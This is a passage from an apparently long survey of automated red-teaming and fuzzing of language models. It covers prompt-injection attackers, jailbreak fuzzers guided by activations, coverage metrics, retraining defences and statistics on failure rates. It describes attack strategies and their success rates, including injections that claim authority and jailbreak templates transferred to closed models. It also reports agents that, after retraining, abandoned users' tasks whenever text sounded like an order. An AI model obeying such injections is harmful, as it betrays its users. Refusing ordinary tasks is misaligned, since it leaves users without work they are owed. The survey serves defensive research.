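Hu and colleagues also measured how many distinct topics the successful prompts cover and how closely the prompts resemble real users' messages. They found trade-offs among these goals. A red-teamer can fill more cells by relying on one effective trick, which reduces topic variety, or by using wording that no ordinary user would write. They suggested prioritizing coverage when looking for risks and resemblance to real messages when estimating how often a product will fail in use.

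Code coverage counts every line a test runs, whether or not anything goes wrong, but this measure counts a cell only when a prompt succeeds. A correct program can therefore have full code coverage, while a perfectly safe model would have 0% coverage however thoroughly testers had examined it. Hu and colleagues note that a high figure can mean either a better red-teaming method or a less safe model. Reporting the number of attempts in each cell as well would distinguish untested cells from those where every attempt failed.

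### Learned attackers and their favourite strategies

Perez and colleagues' question writer succeeded often by repeating one idea, and newer attackers trained by reinforcement learning have the same tendency. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) measured this tendency using a published taxonomy of prompt injection with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Their tool, AutoPI, uses a language model to write one injection for each sub-technique and rework those that fail. Users can also skip this step and only rework a known attack, called the seed.

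The table shows results for attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, the set of assistant tasks also used to test AgentVigil. Climbing the Hill is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner draws on a library of strategies it collected earlier by attacking the same model. For the success rates, every attacker had the same limit on computing, while the technique counts come from longer runs.

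| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, reworking the seed | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The attacker in Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios but relied on few techniques, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim to authority. AutoPI's two settings had the same trade-off. Reworking the seed broke more scenarios, while the sweep got more techniques to work.

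This comparison favours AutoPI, which searches the same taxonomy used for scoring. Damianakis and Psounis therefore labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone and compared equal numbers of them. With 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5, which left AutoPI with a much smaller lead over PIMiner. They also measured variety with embeddings, which don't depend on the taxonomy. Across all scenarios, PIMiner equalled AutoPI on one embedding model and beat it on another, but AutoPI led on both for the scenarios that the seed hadn't already broken.

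He and colleagues examined two other attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both sets of developers had tried to prevent repetition by rewarding unusual wording or text unlike earlier attacks. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their attacker could earn such a reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while keeping the same strategy.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, and an algorithm condenses thousands of descriptions into a short dictionary of recurring strategies. For a new injection, a second model rates from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary already explains it, and the tool rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. The bonus is

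bonus = success · (1 − explained),

where success is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if not. A successful injection rated 5 is fully explained and earns nothing extra. One rated 2 has an explained score of 0.25 and earns 0.75. An injection that fails earns no bonus however original it is.

He and colleagues used the same scores to test whether the older attackers had stopped finding new strategies. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes up to successive points in training and measured how well the dictionaries explained a separate set of attacks. With Qwen3-4B as the target, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, while PIPETTE's later reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the early part of training. The evidence comes from one family of outside attacks and depends on language models to extract and rate the strategies. PIPETTE was also trained on the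 kind of score used in this test.

Developers often retrain a model on the attacks a red-teamer found, so a red-teamer that tries a narrow range of attacks can leave them with thousands of rewordings of a problem they already know about.

### Who writes the grid

A program's code determines how many lines and branches there are to cover, whereas the tester chooses the cells of a grid and therefore the denominator of its coverage. Suppose a search has filled 80 of 100 cells and the 20 empty ones make up two risk categories. Deleting those categories would raise coverage from 80% to 100% without a new test. A full grid also provides no evidence about harms it doesn't list.

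Even with the same list of risks, the wording of the instructions matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from open requests for any bad behaviour to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They took five real sets of instructions and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them with PAIR. The researchers sent the results to five open models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

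The choice of harm changed the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and the choice of model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. If 17% of attacks succeed, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the success rate to about 20.3%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21.2%. Changing the harm therefore mattered almost as much as changing the model, although these estimates are based on only three kinds of harm and five models.

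The success of attacks also depended on how specific the instructions were. On the model GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only physical harm, compared with about 5% when they named a more specific physical harm. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions worked best on average across the five models. A cell may therefore look safe because its label is too broad or too narrow to produce good attacks. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of an exercise largely decide the range of risks it covers, and that a report should disclose the instructions. The main experiment used one fairly weak attacker and one judge, but the main patterns also appeared when a stronger commercial model served as the attacker or the target.

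Code coverage has a similar gap. If a programmer forgets that years divisible by 400 are leap years, the code has no line for that rule, and tests can run every line without trying the year 2000. But a tester can't remove untested code from the total, and two testers who measure the same program use the same list of lines.

Published taxonomies can supply some of that stability. Jailbreak-Zero's 14 policies come from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and Damianakis and Psounis applied one taxonomy to every attacker. A tester who uses someone else's list can't drop difficult categories unnoticed, though the list may be incomplete. Testers can instead build categories from the failures they find, as PIPETTE does with its dictionary and STELLAR-D's evaluation does with its clusters. They then don't have to foresee the categories, but the total includes only failures that some method has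 already found, so reaching every cluster doesn't indicate that the search is complete.

### Gaps that a success rate hides

A grid is more useful for showing what has not been tested than for showing that testing is complete. An attack success rate does not show what was left out. Sorting Perez and colleagues' questions by theme would have put most of them in a single cell and made the gaps elsewhere obvious.

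Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, a red-teaming system for agents that counts each new combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate vulnerability. ASPIRE succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and found 24 vulnerabilities when it only exploited attacks that already worked, whereas it succeeded in 40.0% of attempts and found 81 when it only explored. Choosing by success rate alone would therefore have meant using the search that found fewer vulnerabilities.

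The same counts can change which defence looks best. Of three defences ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate the most, but MELON removed more of the vulnerabilities (18.8% compared with 12.5%). Neither reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

Categories also let a tester examine one weakness at a time, which can matter more than the overall figure. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, injecting text that imitates the format of a conversation, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but an unrestricted search doesn't necessarily devote enough attempts to the weakest spot.

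## Signals from inside the model as feedback, 2024 to 2026

A language model's activations don't depend on a tester's choice of categories, as the cells of a grid do, so they might guide a fuzzer the way code edges guide AFL. The fuzzer could record the activations each prompt produces and keep the prompts that produce new ones.

Critics of neuron coverage, the share of units that a test set activates above a threshold, had already questioned the use of internal signals as feedback when testing image classifiers. Three later studies of language models seem to conflict. One used activations to separate jailbreaks from ordinary questions with more than 90% accuracy. Another found that errors add hardly more coverage than harmless noise. The third used a score computed from activations to find failures that ordinary fuzzers missed.

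### Coverage on ordinary and jailbreak queries

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters (OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it). They first had to determine which coverage criteria were practical to compute. Storing the models' hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer to the next, took 5.2 terabytes for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. They estimated that those queries amounted to 0.0002% of the training data.

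This ruled out every criterion that needs a pass over the training data, so Zhou and colleagues dropped surprise coverage, along with k-multisection, neuron boundary and strong neuron activation coverage, which depend on each neuron's range in training. They also dropped two criteria designed for small networks, one of which took hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage.

They then measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 queries of one kind at a time. The table shows the average rise in coverage across the four models in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

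| Criterion | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 jailbreak queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz's distance criterion | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

A useful coverage criterion should barely change when paraphrases are added to the test set, because they repeat what the ordinary queries already tested, but it should rise when jailbreaks are added. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage met both conditions most consistently. NLC rose by 109% on OPT-125M but by only 5% on Llama 2.

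The criterion that counts top-k patterns failed. It records the most active unit in each layer and counts the different combinations. In Llama 2's attention layers, each of 1,500 ordinary queries produced a different combination. A fuzzer that used this criterion would keep nearly every input it tried, whereas Go's fuzzer kept 21 of about 1.4 million in the session described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the groups separated best at the last token of the query, and that the difference shrank as the larger models wrote their replies. A tester can therefore take this measurement before the model answers.

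The rise in coverage doesn't show that the jailbreaks had defeated a model's safety training. Neuron coverage rose most, by 24%, on Pythia, which has had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreak queries differ from plain harmful requests partly because they contain unusual templates and instructions. To separate these explanations, they would have needed harmless queries in equally unusual wording.

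### A detector with 93.61% accuracy

Zhou and colleagues next trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreak queries, using 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 jailbreak queries. A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each with an attention layer, and the classifier receives the number of active units in each of these layers. OPT-125M has 12 blocks, so each query becomes 12 numbers.

They tested the detector on six collections of queries, some from sources absent from its training data. Accuracy was 95.23% on OPT-125M, 93.92% on Llama 2 and 91.69% on Pythia, which gives the average of 93.61%. They did not test it on Gemma. The average weights each collection equally and hides some weak results. On Pythia, the detector wrongly flagged 18% of 817 ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and missed 23% of the queries that the GCG attack produced.

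The detector uses the same activations as neuron coverage but doesn't measure coverage, which depends on which units earlier tests have reached. The detector has no record of earlier tests. For example, if each of two queries activates 60 of a layer's 100 units, the classifier receives the number 60 both times. The pair's combined coverage could be anything from 60%, if both activate the same units, to 100%, if they share only 20.

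Its labels also came from the collections, not from the models' replies, so it learned to recognise the kind of text that jailbreakers write, whether or not the text works. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give a reason for caution about such results. They examined classifiers that read hidden states to spot malicious requests, and found that the classifiers had learned instruction patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The classifiers did poorly on data unlike their training data, and simple statistics on short word sequences performed about as well.

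### Errors and noise

Coverage could rise because a test set triggers errors or simply because it adds unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained language models for tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, then made small changes to the inputs, such as typos or synonyms. Changing "How" to "Htow" did not change one model's answer, so that input counted as noise. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model call two different questions equivalent, so that input counted as an error.

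The paper tests seven criteria, including the three that Zhou and colleagues had dropped because finding each neuron's range took too much computation. It covers five models but breaks down the coverage results for only three: BERT (2018, 110 million parameters), T5 (2019, 220 million) and a version of Llama 2 (2023, 7 billion). All three are old, and the first two are tiny by current standards.

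Errors raised coverage only slightly more than noise did. In Llama 2, 5,000 correctly classified inputs had a neuron boundary coverage of 45.0%, and adding 5,000 errors from one attack raised it to 67.5%. But for models of Llama 2's type, noise raised this measure by 21.6 percentage points on average, and errors raised it by 22.1. Across all the criteria and models, errors added only 0.32% more coverage than noise, or 0.28% according to another passage in the paper. The difference was statistically reliable for most criteria, but far too small for a tester to use to identify which inputs had exposed a fault.

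Neuron boundary coverage counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training, and almost any misspelled word can produce some. Ren and colleagues also averaged each unit's activation over all input tokens, which may have diluted the effect of a single changed word.

The same criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of 5,000 different texts with two sets of slight variations on a small sample of them, one also of 5,000 and one larger. A criterion passed if it scored the varied set highest and the larger set of variations second. They tested seven criteria at various thresholds, 11 settings in all, on three models, and 26 of the 33 cases passed. On translation and summarisation, 18 of 22 passed.

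Six of the seven failures have a known cause. Three came from NLC and its variant, whose scores can fall or change with the order of the tests. The other three came from neuron coverage at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, for example, both the varied set and the repetitive ones covered 100% of BERT's neurons.

In a similar test of balance, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 inputs from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage ranked the three sets as expected in 30 of 33 cases.

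### Fuzzing with neuron coverage

Ren and colleagues also ran a coverage-guided fuzzer on text. It started from 1,000 seeds, generated 10,000 inputs using changes such as synonyms, repetition and altered tenses, and kept inputs that raised coverage. The table shows how many of the 10,000 changed the model's answer.

| Feedback | Inputs that caused an error |
|---|---|
| None, random changes only | 1,589 |
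| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The three criteria together raised the yield from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the abstract gives the higher figure and the counts support it. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 errors, while two runs of 10,000 independent inputs would typically differ by about 50 errors by chance. The other criteria did better, although they too had hardly distinguished errors from noise.

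Ren and colleagues explain that a weak signal can still help a fuzzer because it accumulates. An input that reaches unusual activations stays in the queue, and further changes to it may make the model give a wrong answer. Edge coverage helps AFL in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues tried coverage guidance on jailbreaks in a small pilot with Llama 2 and five starting prompts. GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, and the search continued from the version that added the most coverage. By the fifth round, this search had 32 successes, compared with 12 for a search that continued from a random version. The pilot doesn't show whether coverage would beat the pass-or-fail feedback that GPTFuzzer uses. The search may also have done well because jailbreak wording tends to raise coverage on these models, so favouring new activations also favours text that resembles a jailbreak.

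### A score for prompts that fail

Pass-or-fail feedback gives a search little help against models that rarely fail. *NeuronFuzz* replaces it with a continuous "alarm score" based on the model's activations as the model processes the prompt. The score is high when the activations resemble those that harmful requests usually produce.

To build the score, the researchers recorded activations for thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted simple classifiers to 100 random samples of these data and kept only the units that consistently pointed towards harm. They then trained a final classifier on the selected units:

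alarm score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b)).

Here z₁ to z_k are the rescaled activations of the k selected units, and the weights w₁ to w_k and the constant b come from training. If a model refuses two prompts, and the sum in the formula is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, their scores are about 0.98 and 0.88. A judge would mark both as failed attacks, but the fuzzer can use the lower score to choose the second prompt to continue from.

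Wang and colleagues' criticism applies here too, since a classifier could learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of the harm. To reduce this risk, the training data included 1,000 pairs that placed a harmful and a harmless question in the same template, so the classifier couldn't infer the label from the template. Without these pairs, the fuzzer found a failure in Llama 3.1 for 74% of questions, down from 100%.

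The researchers checked the score against 4,000 harmful requests in jailbreak templates for each of five models. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, prompts that succeeded averaged 0.557 and those that failed averaged 0.937. The gap was similar on the other models. For three of the models, the researchers sorted the prompts into ten groups by score. Success rates rose almost steadily as the score fell, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98, though averaging within groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individual prompts. The other two models had too few successes for this analysis; on GPT-OSS-20B, only about 14 prompts (0.35%) succeeded.

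The main experiment gave the fuzzer 100 harmful questions and counted how many it found at least one failure for. The table compares the fuzzer with the unchanged starting templates and with LLM-Fuzzer, the later version of GPTFuzzer.

| Model | Starting templates | LLM-Fuzzer | *NeuronFuzz* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 18% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 36% | 100% | 100% |
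| Gemma-4-E4B | 4% | 49% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 48% | 96% |

The score made a difference on Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, where successes were rare, but little on the three models that LLM-Fuzzer could already break. It also saved computing time, because the model had to generate a reply only to confirm a result. LLM-Fuzzer, by comparison, needed 180 to 304 replies for each question it succeeded on.

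Much of the gain came from the way the tool changed its prompts, not just from better feedback. In a separate test on GPT-OSS-20B, the continuous score alone brought success to 21%, while the full tool reached 99%.

The researchers call their classifier the SafetyOracle, but in standard fuzzing terms it supplies feedback. The actual oracle is a separate step in which two safety classifiers read the model's reply and people decide when the classifiers disagree.

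### Detecting, exploring and steering

The three studies used activations for different purposes. A detector must distinguish between kinds of input. A measure of exploration must show how much of the model's range of behaviour a whole test set has reached. A signal that steers a search must show which of two failed attempts came closer to the goal.

A score that detects harmful requests well may still guide a fuzzer poorly. A perfect detector could give every harmful request a score of 1, leaving the fuzzer nothing to follow, just as a true-or-false flag in a program gives a search no guidance. *NeuronFuzz* reports an experiment close to this case. On Llama 3.1, a simpler way of choosing units separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the full method. A randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97.4% of the time, compared with 98.9%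 for the full method. But the simpler score was worse at ranking jailbreak attempts, and the fuzzer found failures for only 82% of the questions, compared with all of them under the full method. With randomly chosen units, it found failures for 16%.

The first two studies agree more closely on exploration than their headline results suggest. Neuron coverage fell by about 4% when Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the 1,500 ordinary queries with paraphrases of others in the set. It therefore reflected the loss of variety, as did most of the criteria Ren and colleagues tested. Neither result shows that a test set with high coverage has found most of a model's failures. The errors in Ren and colleagues' study were also misspellings that confused a classifier, which is a different kind of failure from a safety-trained model answering a harmful request.

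The alarm score is a fitness function, like the branch distance in Korel's test generator, because it ranks failed attempts. It is tied to a particular goal, and a prompt's score doesn't depend on which prompts the fuzzer has already tried. Coverage needs no goal, but it does depend on earlier inputs, so running the same input again adds nothing.

The alarm score is less reliable than a branch distance, which is computed from the condition in the program and reaches 0 exactly when the condition holds. The alarm score is a statistical estimate, and no value of it guarantees that an attempt worked. Successful jailbreaks had average scores between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model, so the tester still has to check the reply.

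A fitness function also doesn't stop a search from repeating one successful trick. The five measures in *NeuronFuzz* cover successes and the effort they took, but not how many kinds of failure the search found. A fuzzer could use the alarm score to move towards a failure and a separate record to avoid repeating itself, as STELLAR-D does with its archive.

*RACC* (2026) attempts to make coverage more relevant to safety. It builds on research which found that a small number of directions in a model's hidden states capture safety concepts, and it measures coverage along those directions instead of neuron by neuron. This would require less computation and ignore much of the novelty that comes from misspellings or an unusual topic. However, coverage would lose some of the independence that made it attractive, because someone must first decide which concepts count as safety concepts.

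### Access to the weights

All these methods need the model's weights or a developer willing to record activations for the tester. *NeuronFuzz* also needs gradients. Developers can use such signals on their own models, but a customer who sends prompts to a commercial chatbot usually gets back only text. Even with access, the measurements can take a lot of computing resources. NLC stores a number for every pair of units in a layer, so doubling the layer's width quadruples the storage. The alarm score takes fewer resources because it uses only a few units, but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model they searched.

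An outside tester can search on an open model and try the resulting templates on a closed one. The researchers did this with templates optimised on Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. On six models available to them only through an online service, the best template succeeded on an average of 44.1% of questions, ranging from 17.2% on Grok 4.5 to 85.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when a template fails on the closed model, the tester has no score showing how close it came.

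## Repair, planted faults and when to stop, 2024 to 2026

When a fuzzer crashes an ordinary program, a programmer can usually remove the fault by correcting a few lines of code. A language model has no such lines to correct, so its developer can filter out the offending prompt, which stops little beyond that wording, or train the model further on the attacks that worked. Further training changes the same parameters that produce every other reply, so the developer has to test whether the failure and similar ones have gone, and what else has changed.

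### Retraining on known attacks

Goel and colleagues tried this with Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They collected 1,171 prompts that TurboFuzzLLM had used to attack it successfully, and paired each one with a safe reply that Gemma had written to the same question. They then fine-tuned the model on these pairs and attacked it again.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New fuzzing run: share of 200 questions answered | 100% | 26% |
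| New fuzzing run: queries per success | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Old templates: share of 100 questions answered | 100% | 35% |
| Best single old template | 75% | 16% |

Replaying the old templates is the closest equivalent to a regression test. A third of the old failures remained after retraining, which would not count as a fix in software but is a real gain here. Both tests also overstate the improvement, because every question in them had supplied at least one training prompt. Goel and colleagues did not test the retrained model on new questions or report whether it had started to refuse harmless ones.

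Attacks of a different type can undo such gains. R2D2's developers trained it against GCG, an attack that adds strings of odd characters found by optimisation. Goel and colleagues reprint results in which two variants of GCG succeeded on at most 0.5% of questions against R2D2, while PAIR, which rewrites whole prompts, succeeded on 57.5%.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

He and colleagues tested whether a red-teamer that succeeds more often also supplies better training data. They ran two learned attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working injections, while PISmith broke 68.75% and collected 7,132. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that neither collection contained.

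The copy retrained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded on 47.5% of tasks against it, compared with 27.5% against the other copy. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, and PISmith's data gave the worse result in three of the four cases. The gap was eight tasks out of 40 in the first case and only one or two in the others. This is fairly strong evidence that doubling the number of successes did not help, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

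They blame repetition, which may leave the model able to resist only a few strategies. Their attacker, which gets a bonus for new strategies, produced the best training data in all four cases. With Qwen3-4B and the same training method, the strongest attack succeeded on 20.0% of tasks. Their attacker also collected the most injections, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Training on a narrow set of attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), cited by Damianakis and Psounis, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7% after generated attacks that clustered on two templates were added to the training data. In the same paper, training the agent to check whether an action serves the user's task before taking it worked better. The success rate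 of fixed attacks held out from training fell from 19.6% to 4.19%, though a genetic search that adapted to the model still succeeded 27.5% of the time, down from 40.0%.

Retraining can also make an agent less useful. Qwen3-4B completed 61.86% of 97 attack-free tasks before supervised training on RL-Hammer's injections and 49.48% afterward, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 40.21% to 15.46%. He and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to stop whenever a document contained text that sounded like an order. Retraining by reinforcement learning usually reduced usefulness less, but it scored each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so an agent that obeyed the attacker got the same score as one that ignored the attacker but gave up on the user's task.

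Their remedy scores individual words. During training, the developer knows where the injection is and can calculate how likely the model would be to write each word if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Words that are more likely when it is told to ignore the injection receive a bonus. With this bonus and the same check on the user's task, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before retraining. On GPT-OSS-20B, the full method cut the success rate of a genetic search from 92.5% to 10.0%. The search used a small attacking model and no instructions aimed at this defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

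### Red-teamers inside the training process

Developers of commercial models now use automated red-teamers to supply training data. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the one that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6. The attacker trains alongside several defending models. It earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting the injection and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

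To keep the attacks realistic, the rules let the attacker change only a single tool result or a few unimportant files, such as one search result or one downloaded report. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. OpenAI used many defenders because attackers trained against only one tended to settle on a few strategies.

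Wallace and colleagues held back several kinds of data to test whether the training generalised. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding, out of training. The model resisted more than 50% of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. This is clear evidence of generalisation, but up to half of the attacks still succeeded in the worst case.

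GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitated the model's own private reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It also resisted every attack that people had written for a public competition in 2025, although a grading error made one appear to succeed. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded.

The competition attacks are a weak test because people wrote them, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that human red-teamers broke GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, compared with 84% for GPT-Red. OpenAI ran all of the harder tests, and most of them used attacks from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training data. An attacker built by someone else would be a better check. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in more than their safety training, so comparing them doesn't isolate what GPT-Red contributed. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red had less training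 on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

Google has used the same approach. SecurityWeek quotes its security researchers as saying that they fine-tuned Gemini on injections from their automated red-teamer, so that it would ignore the planted instructions and carry out the user's request. Anthropic encountered what programmers would call a regression, where a fix in one place causes a fault in another. Damianakis and Psounis, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that training early versions to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text pasted by a user.

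### Layers of defence

A developer who fixes failures one at a time has to anticipate every attack strategy, while an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis describe a growing view that developers can contain prompt injection but are unlikely ever to eliminate it. If that is right, developers will never be able to declare a model fixed, however much they retrain it.

The usual reply is that a lower failure rate is still worth having, and that several imperfect defences can lower it further. Google DeepMind (2025) calls for "multiple layers of defense". Besides a trained model, these can include classifiers that screen inputs, rules that limit the agent's actions, and requests for the user's confirmation. If a model obeys 2% of injections, a classifier misses 10%, and the two fail independently, 0.2% of injections get through. But the failures may not be independent, since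 an injection that reads like ordinary business text could fool both, and an attacker who searches against the whole system will look for such injections.

Damianakis and Psounis tested this partly by replaying 351 injections that had worked on an unprotected agent. With three different defences around the same model, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections worked again. The defences also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The injections had not been adapted to the defences, so an attacker who searched against them would probably do better. Other researchers reported that most of twelve published defences failed more than 90% of the time once the attacker adapted.

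Some defences move the repair back into ordinary code. In CaMeL, one model writes the agent's plan from the user's request alone, and another model, which cannot use tools, reads the outside data, so text in an email can't add a step to the plan. In tests by He and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 1.71% of the time against CaMeL and 33.29% of the time with no defence. The restriction makes tasks harder when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. With attacks present, the agent completed 37.05% of users' tasks, compared with 44.48% with no defence.

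### A failure rate

Because chatbots choose words partly at random, a failure has a probability, and small probabilities add up over many tries. If each try has an independent chance p of failing, then

chance of at least one failure in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 63%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are attacks placed in the user's own message. At that rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries and more than a 99% chance in 10,000.

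Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are much easier to break than others. The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B. If every scenario had that same chance on every attempt, five attempts would have broken about 94% of them. The attacker had broken only 87.4% after 100 attempts, so a minority of scenarios resisted almost everything it tried. An average failure rate of 0.1% could likewise mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries, or that one prompt in a thousand works every time. An attacker who finds a prompt that always works can reuse it.

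Regression tests therefore need repetition. Suppose a prompt succeeded 20% of the time before retraining. A single refusal afterwards is weak evidence of a fix, because the old model would have refused 80% of the time too. Fourteen refusals in a row would show with 95% confidence that the success rate had fallen below 20%, and 299 would show that it was below 1%.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

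A model may answer thousands of test questions safely and still fail when millions of people use it. To find early signs of such failures, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each test query. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, this probability can be calculated from the model's word probabilities, even when the text never appears in a reply. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger.

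The prediction uses the score −ln(−ln p), which rises by roughly the same amount among the riskiest queries each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that, among a tester's 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 10⁻⁶. The tenth-riskiest stands for the worst of 100 queries, and the riskiest for the worst of 1,000. Because the score rises in equal steps, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, here by a quarter, from 8 to 6.

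| Number of queries | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, or about 0.3% |

A tester who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries would therefore expect the worst query in a million to fail about once in 300 tries. Jones and colleagues fit the line to several of the highest scores instead of two. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemicals. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it cannot predict a new kind of jailbreak that changes what people send.

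### What "nothing found" supports

If a test finds no failures at all, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n this limit is about 3/n. With 10,000 independent runs and no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 300 failures daily at that rate. If the judge misses a fifth of real failures, the limit rises to about 0.04%.

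This bound holds only if the test inputs resemble real use. A fuzzer chooses inputs that look likely to cause a failure or that are variants of inputs that did. If it finds no failures in 10,000 attempts, ordinary users may well see a failure less than once in 3,000 uses, but the bound doesn't establish that, and it doesn't cover an attacker with better ideas. The Good-Turing estimate from software fuzzing, which also bounds the chance of a first failure, has the same limitation.

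A search can still yield a failure rate if the tester knows how the search distorts the sample. In importance sampling, the tester draws risky inputs more often and then gives each one less weight. If a kind of input appears 100 times as often in the test as in real use, each failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that this worked better than ordinary random sampling for estimating very rare outputs, using small models and inputs drawn from precisely defined distributions. A fuzzer that rewrites jailbreak templates does not draw from a defined distribution, so nobody can calculate how much more often it produces a given prompt than users do.

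### Faults planted on purpose

Another way to interpret an empty result is to check whether the tester would have noticed a failure. In 1970, before mutation testing was well known, Gerald Weinberg proposed adding known errors to a program without telling the programmer where they were. He called this bebugging, and others call it fault seeding. He took the idea from air defence, where a radar system showed its operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure how many they noticed.

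Harlan Mills of IBM used seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remained. If testers find s of S seeded faults and also find n real ones, the estimated total number of real faults is

N = n · S / s.

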